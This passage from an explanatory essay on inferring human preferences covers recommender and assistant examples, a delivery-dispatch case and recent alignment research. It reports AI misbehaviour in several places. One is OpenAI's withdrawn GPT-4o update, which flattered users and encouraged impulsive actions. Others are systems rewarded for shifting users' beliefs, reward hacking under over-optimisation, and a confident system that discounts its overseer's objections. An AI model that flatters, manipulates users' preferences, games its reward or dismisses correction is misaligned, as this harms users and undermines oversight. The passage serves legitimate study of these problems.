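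The researchers describe the confidence scores as well calibrated, which seems generous. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. The system scored 0.17 on emails, slightly better than the 0.18 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 76%. On screens it scored 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored with a constant confidence of 50%. The errors came mostly from too little confidence, which is safer than too much.

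Even an accurate statement about a user may not show what they want. Someone who is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes might want more of them or help to stop looking at them. Shaikh and colleagues recognise this problem and joke about a model that cancels meetings with an academic adviser to make time for ice cream.

A follow-up, *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026), measured how well a program could predict what people do next, using a month of phone activity from 20 people, about 360,000 actions. Another language model scored each predicted sequence from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the person did, and 17.1% of the predictions scored at least 0.5. Of the predictions the program was most confident about, 26% did. A score just above 0.5 is a loose match. In one example at that level, the predicted sequence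 correctly had the person switching between a cricket video and some charts, but most of the individual clicks were wrong. Predicting actions is also closer to behavioural cloning than to inferring a preference, since a program can predict that a user will snooze the alarm again without inferring what the user wants.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of inferred preferences. It gave seven AI agents a fictional phone user's history of 3,051 events, along with 130 requests such as booking "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow. The agents could infer some missing details from the history, such as which restaurant to book, but had to ask a simulated user about others, such as the size of the party.

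| Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven agents | Score |
|---|---|
| Required actions completed | 91.6% |
| Details correct when the history contained the answer | 76.3% |
| Details correct when the agent had to ask | 51.3% |
| Requests completed correctly in every respect | 47.7% |

The 76% may be too high for real users, because the researchers changed the history where evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, until it supported a clear answer. Agents did worse when preferences had shifted, for instance when a traveller who had mostly taken window seats had recently switched to the aisle. A longer history was of limited help. One smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, got 35% of the inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events, and it did no better with the full history.

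### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The update also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. After seeing how the update behaved, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

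OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

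This is OpenAI's early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company said memory can make flattery worse in some cases.

The tests before the release used the same kind of evidence as the training. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when such trials look good.

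A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, so the two-selves model doesn't fully explain what went wrong. Users may have sincerely approved of answers that were bad for them. For example, someone who asks whether to quit their job rates the answer right after reading it, long before they find out whether the advice was good.

### When the system changes the user

The system may change a user's preferences while learning them, a possibility we have ignored so far. For example, a person who hears every day that their ideas are brilliant may come to expect praise, and then rate honest answers lower than they would have before.

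*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process with a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good for one version of the person and bad for another.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one has a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and to a believer each further one is worth 100. A program that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen,

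Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), with each step scored by Bob's state of mind θₜ at the time,

is ahead after three steps and does best by converting him at once. The program needs no intention to manipulate anyone. Bob's reactions are part of the environment, and changing them is one way to collect more reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time use roughly this objective.

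The argument is about what such training rewards, and the evidence that feeds actually change people is weaker. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Guess and colleagues found that the rankings on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

One proposal is to score everything by the person's initial preferences. That protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but if he already believes them, the program shows them to him forever. A therapy chatbot scored by a patient's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

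Letting the person's final self decide has the opposite problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health, because that could be easier than helping her eat well. Alice would end up content with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

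A designer can also make the program less far-sighted, so that it gains less from changing people now to please them later. With a horizon of one step, the program would leave Bob alone. But Carroll and colleagues show that a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence people. A more cautious proposal is to reward influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. However, different versions of a person often disagree, and such cautious rules frequently leave the system with nothing it may do.

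Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. They are still fairly hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self's preferences count.

They also point out that we can't tell from the rewards alone whether an influence is bad. Suppose the system persuades Bob to take up running, which he hates on the first day and loves from then on. The rewards could be the same as before, −100 and then 100 a day, but most people would say that the system had helped him.

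## Acting on an inferred objective

Even if Bob's preferences never changed, a system could serve him badly by pursuing an estimate of them too hard. An inferred objective usually describes the recorded choices fairly well because it was fitted to them. But software that searches for the best-scoring plan soon reaches plans that nobody has made, where there is the least evidence that the score is right.

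### Plans nobody has tried

Suppose the depot has always locked its gates at six, so no plan in the dispatcher's log involves overtime. Then it starts staying open all night. We can't tell from the log how many kilometres one hour of a driver's overtime is worth, because the dispatcher could never choose overtime. A fitting program that favours small weights will set the weight on overtime to zero. In the table, the true weight is 12 km per hour and *w* is 5.

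| Plan | Length | Hard stops | Overtime | Inferred cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vans, as usual | 92 km | 2 | None | 102 | 102 |
| Two vans, one back at 6.15 | 88 km | 2 | 15 minutes | 98 | 101 |
| One van does everything | 70 km | 2 | 4 hours | 80 | 128 |

The software picks the single van, the worst plan of the three. A small step in the direction the formula gives would have helped slightly. The weight on hard stops is exactly right in this example, so estimating it more precisely would change nothing.

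*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a general version of this. If an objective rewards only some attributes of an outcome and the optimisation settles on an answer, the other attributes, such as the driver's evening in this example, end up at their lowest possible level.

Optimisation also makes ordinary estimation errors more harmful. Suppose many plans are equally good, and the formula's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 km. On average, the best-looking of ten plans looks 3 km better than it is, and the best-looking of a million looks almost 10 km better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about language models. A learned reward can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made and still mislead, because optimisation concentrates on answers that the reward scores too highly.

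A small error in a learned reward can also have a large effect when it treats a means to a goal as valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task in which a program passes through an intermediate state on its way to a valuable goal. The learned reward wrongly gives the intermediate state a twentieth of the goal's value. After each visit to the goal, the program has to spend a long time earning little, so it collects more of the learned reward by staying in the intermediate state forever.

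### Staying close to the record

One defence is to limit how far the software's behaviour may move from the behaviour on record. Developers of language models commonly do this with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one. The best policy under such a penalty has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × score),

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. Suppose the old policy chose the single van one time in a thousand and the usual plan otherwise. The single van scores 22 km better. If η is 0.1 per kilometre, its share rises to just under 1%, but if η is 0.5, it rises to 98%. A plan with an old probability of zero stays at zero whatever its score. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robots trained on learned visual rewards, uses this formula to predict which outcomes optimisation will make more common.

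How much divergence is safe depends on the data. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues found that the true reward first rose with the square root of the divergence and later fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of human comparisons limits the gain. In their simplified model,

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))).

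*K* is the divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in the quality of possible answers, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. *K* should therefore be roughly log(*pM*), since increasing it further can't raise this limit and risks over-optimisation.

Because of the logarithm, the attainable gain grows slowly with more data. Doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in performance. The experiments used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they don't test how well the formula accounts for people's systematic mistakes.

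In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or even random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

Staying close to the dispatcher's past choices protects against bizarre plans, but it also preserves habits such as keeping vans out of the old town.

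### The best worst case

Often many objectives fit the record, and software can look for a plan that does well under all of them. In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire treated this as a game against an opponent who picks the weights. The program chooses the policy π that

maximises the smallest value of θ · (μ(π) − μ(expert)) over all allowed weights θ.

μ stands for the feature counts that Abbeel and Ng used, with each feature scored so that more is better. Copying the expert makes the expression zero under every θ, so the best worst case can't be below zero. So, apart from sampling error, the program does at least as well as the expert under the true weights, as long as those weights are among the ones allowed. It can do better if the expert was wasting something.

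The dispatcher's choices on the first two mornings were consistent with any *w* from 3 to 10. Suppose that on a new morning the usual route is 50 km with 3 hard stops, and there are three alternatives.

| Route | Length | Hard stops | Gain over usual route if *w* = 3 | Gain if *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 44 km | 4 | 3 km | −4 km |
| Q | 56 km | 1 | 0 km | 14 km |
| R | 52 km | 2 | 1 km | 8 km |

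With the earlier best estimate of 5.8, the software would choose Q. Under the worst-case rule, it would choose R, which is at least 1 km better than the usual route for every *w* in the range. But for the misinformed dispatcher who doesn't mind hard parking, *w* is 0, and R is 2 km worse.

The rule can also handle overtime if somebody lists it as a feature and supplies a range of possible weights. Suppose an hour of overtime counts as anywhere from 0 to 20 km of driving. The software rejects the single-van plan, which saves 22 km but adds overtime that could count as 80 km. It also rejects the plan with one van back at 6.15, which saves 4 km but adds overtime that could count as 5 km. At the true weight of 12 km per hour, this plan is slightly better than the usual one. A wider range makes the guarantee more likely to hold, but it also makes the software reject more good plans.

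### Doing better than the people observed

Copying and worst-case methods start from what people did, including their mistakes. If people can also rank their attempts, a program can learn what makes one attempt better than another and try to improve on the best. In 2019, Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward that gave higher totals to higher-ranked demonstrations. If the demonstrations took 60, 55 and 50 minutes and the shortest ranked best, the program would try to finish in 45. In video games and simulated robot tasks, programs trained this way often did much better than the best demonstration.

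A follow-up the same year replaced the human rankings with automatic ones. It trained a model to imitate the demonstrator, added increasing amounts of random error to the model's actions, and assumed that more error made the result worse. But neither method guarantees that a trend continues beyond the demonstrations. For example, a delivery driver might get the time down to 45 minutes only by speeding.

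Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, instead looks for weights whose best plan is at least as good as the recorded plan on every measure, not just on the weighted total. Suppose the dispatcher's log contains these two mornings.

| | Dispatcher's route | Other routes available |
|---|---|---|
| Morning 1 | 50 km, 3 hard stops | 50 km with 1, or 44 km with 4 |
| Morning 2 | 50 km, 2 hard stops | 45 km with 3 |

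On morning 1 the dispatcher accepted two hard stops that brought no benefit. The suboptimality loss, which compares the recorded route with the best available one, is 2*w* for this mistake when *w* is at least 2. Lowering *w* reduces that loss, and the total over both mornings is smallest at *w* = 2. Software using that value would take the 45 km route on morning 2, which has more hard stops than the dispatcher accepted.

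Kitaoka's outperformance loss changes the comparison:

loss = score of the best available plan − score of the best plan that matches or beats the recorded one on every measure.

On morning 1, the 50 km route with one hard stop is at least as good as the dispatcher's on both measures. The loss is therefore zero whenever that route is optimal, and the dispatcher's mistake no longer lowers the estimate of *w*. The loss over both mornings is zero for any *w* of 5 or more. With such a *w*, the software would correct the mistake on morning 1 and choose the same route as the dispatcher on morning 2.

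Kitaoka tested the two losses on five problems with three optimisation methods each, and scored them by how far the resulting plans fell short of the recorded ones on any measure. The new loss scored better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was one method on a knapsack problem (packing items of different values into limited space), and that method probably needed more computing time. With another method on the same problem, the new loss produced weights whose plans outperformed every recorded plan in 76 to 98% of runs, compared with at most 16% for the suboptimality loss.

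Those knapsack plans suited the method, because Kitaoka had created them by making optimal plans worse. The new loss also did better on real data about which papers researchers cite, in 92 of 100 runs on one data set and 81 of 100 on another with the same optimisation method. But the scoring rule measured exactly what the new loss is designed to achieve, so these results don't show that the loss recovers people's objectives better.

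Everyone must also agree on which measures to list and which direction is better for each. The direction is easy to agree on for kilometres but not for stock at Dow, where planners wanted neither too much nor too little. If nobody lists overtime, a plan that beats the dispatcher's on distance and parking could still keep a driver out until ten.

Sometimes no weights can explain a choice. Suppose the dispatcher chose a 46 km route with 3 hard stops over a 40 km route with 5 and a 50 km route with 1. Neither alternative is better on both measures, but the choice fits a weighted sum only if *w* is both at least 3 and at most 2. The dispatcher may prefer a compromise, which a weighted sum can't represent.

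### Asking when the answer matters

Software can also treat the objective as unknown and learn more about it before acting. In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, a program treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. While the depot closed at six, a formula that treated overtime as free worked as well as one that treated it as expensive. The formula's zero for overtime is therefore no evidence about the price, and a cautious program would avoid overtime or ask.

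Asking the dispatcher helps only if the answer could change the choice of route. Suppose route A is 40 km with 2 hard stops, route B is 46 km with 1, and *w*, the extra distance in km that the dispatcher would accept to avoid a hard stop, is equally likely to be 4 or 9. B is then either 2 km worse or 3 km better, so choosing B without asking gains 0.5 km on average over always taking A. Asking first lets the software take A when *w* is 4 and B when it is 9, which gains 1.5 km on average. Asking therefore adds 1 km to the average gain, and is worthwhile if the dispatcher would mind the question less than an extra kilometre of driving. If the possible values were 7 and 9, there would be no reason to ask, because B would be better either way.

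An assistance game builds this reasoning into a Markov decision process with two players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the assistant both act, and both try to maximise

the expected value of Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ of the person, *a*ₜ of the assistant; θ).

Only the person knows θ, which determines the reward. The assistant benefits from learning θ because its success depends on it, and the person has a reason to teach the assistant. A dispatcher who knows that the software is learning might choose a slightly worse route today to make a preference clear. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would treat that route as a plain choice or a mistake.

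For years researchers could solve only tiny games of this kind, with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in which an assistant helps a person build a house in an environment based on the computer game Minecraft. The assistant doesn't know which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the person wants. Every correct block earns a point and every wrong one loses a point.

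A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the goal mostly loses points by building. AssistanceZero does better by separating prediction from action. A neural network predicts the intended house and the person's next moves, and the program uses those predictions to search for a good sequence of actions. With a simulated person, AssistanceZero placed about a quarter of the house and saved the person around 65 actions, while an assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved about 4.

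Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when a person broke one block of a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the others. However, the researchers had told participants which house to build, so nobody was unsure of the goal or changed their mind about it.

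*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the person's preference can change every round. It gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. Their average reward approaches at least 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems that most experts believe are different, are the same. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a prescribed learning method, which a busy dispatcher is unlikely to do.

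### Asking about what a demonstrator neglected

A person showing a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget the laptop. In the demonstrations, this looks the same as not caring about the laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the problem by giving each feature its own β:

P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢ*f*ᵢ).

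If βᵢ is near zero because the person wasn't paying attention to feature *i*, the demonstrations contain no information about its weight θᵢ.

Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It compares the variation with simulations of people who do and don't attend to each feature, and a language model screens out irrelevant features. The robot then says, for instance, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. When it fits the reward, it gives the new demonstrations more influence over that feature and the old ones more influence over the rest.

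In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation raised the learned reward's performance by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations given without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after people watched the robot's attempt lowered it by 0.016. Much of the benefit came from knowing what people were attending to. When the researchers fitted the demonstrations that followed an explanation as if people had attended to everything equally, performance fell by 0.017.

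The explanation always named the right feature, so this study didn't test whether the robot could find neglected features in real people's demonstrations. The robot's rule would also miss the dispatcher's overtime, which never varied because the gates were locked.

### Confident and wrong

Keeping track of uncertainty helps only if the possibilities a program considers include the true one. A program that ignores the possibility of false beliefs would become almost certain that *w* is 5.3 from the log of the dispatcher who wrongly believed there were roadworks. It would then stop asking questions, because by its estimate no answer could be worth the interruption. For the same reason, it might treat the dispatcher's objections as slips and assign no value to letting the dispatcher overrule it.

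One reply is to use better models of people. Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated people who pursued the goal almost optimally built much faster than real participants and predicted their actions poorly. Models that combined planning with imitation of five people's recorded play predicted real actions far better and generally produced the most helpful assistants. But imitation works here because the researchers knew which house each person was building. In the dispatcher's case, nobody knows *w*, so a model that predicts the choices well may still be wrong about what caused them.

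Software can also keep several behavioural models and act only when they agree, or become more cautious when none of them fits. The second check would catch a dispatcher whose choices look erratic under every model. It would miss the false belief about roadworks, because the wrong model fits so well. The first check might catch that belief if one of the models allows for outdated information about route A, and asking about the roads would then be more useful than asking about parking. In case the true explanation isn't covered by any of the models, the dispatcher needs a way to stop the software that doesn't depend on the software's estimate.

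### Checks before use

A company can test an inferred objective before letting software act on it. The easiest test is to predict decisions that were kept out of the fitting. If the predictions are poor, something is wrong with the features, the choice sets or the behavioural model. Accurate predictions show only that the formula works for the dispatcher under the old conditions, and a formula that captured a habit would make them too. The formula that treats overtime as free would also pass, because no morning in the log could involve overtime.

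Results on held-out data can also be a poor guide to what happens under optimisation. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when they guide training. *CriticHack* found that an evaluation of a visual reward model could hide failures among the outcomes that optimisation makes more common. A better test would therefore include plans that the software itself proposes.

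Watching people after their environment changes, as in the old town with its new loading bays, can help distinguish between explanations that fit the old data equally well. But this tests the explanations only on what changed, and the dispatcher may take a few weeks to notice the bays.

Interviews like those at Dow can reveal badly wrong weights, and features and beliefs that are missing from the log. Showing the dispatcher the single-van plan and asking what is wrong with it would help, since people may not think of overtime until they see four hours of it. Interviews are much less reliable for exact weights, and people may defend a habit with a reason they have just thought of.

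The company can also run the software's plans on randomly chosen mornings and compare the results with those of the dispatcher's plans. This is the strongest test of whether the software does better on things the company measures. It can catch harm that nobody predicted, but only if somebody records it and waits long enough for it to appear. Overtime appears on the next payslip, but a driver who is tired of late evenings may take a year to resign. Good results don't show that the software has found the dispatcher's objective, because a wrong formula can produce good plans.

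### Norms instead of preferences

All these methods assume that the right target is what somebody prefers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is the wrong target for broadly capable AI systems. In their view, people form preferences from their values and reasons, often for one context at a time. Preferences also change, and some options may not be comparable. A single reward function leaves all of this out. It also doesn't show whether a preference is acceptable, for example when someone wants help hurting another person.

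They propose that a system should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. The system would then use preferences as evidence in doing its job. A good assistant, for example, doesn't presume to know what someone wants, leaves hard choices to them and respects other people's interests. A delivery planner might have a rule that no driver works late without agreeing to it. That would have excluded the single van without anyone having to put a value on overtime, and it would protect drivers even if the dispatcher didn't care about their evenings.

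Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers already do something like this. People who compare a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not which one they would personally enjoy. Researchers often leave this distinction vague. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a substitute. *Position* (2026) goes further and rejects aggregated preferences as a target, partly because they can favour flattery over accuracy.

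The best argument against the proposal is that it doesn't avoid the inference problem. A program that learns what "helpful" means from people's judgements again has a score fitted to limited data, and it can over-optimise that score too. Writing the norms down only partly helps. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, warn that vague written principles can fail in new contexts. They propose more structured descriptions of values, which they concede are "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

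Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected by the norms to agree on them, but a company may have much more say in writing them than its drivers or the residents of the old town. An inferred preference, despite its faults, at least comes from the choices of the person the software is meant to serve.

The disagreement is smaller for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward learning can be suitable where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, as in grocery shopping or trip planning. Planning deliveries is probably similar once the rules about drivers' hours are in place. No norm of good delivery planning determines whether a hard stop is worth three kilometres or ten, so the software would still have to learn that from the dispatcher.
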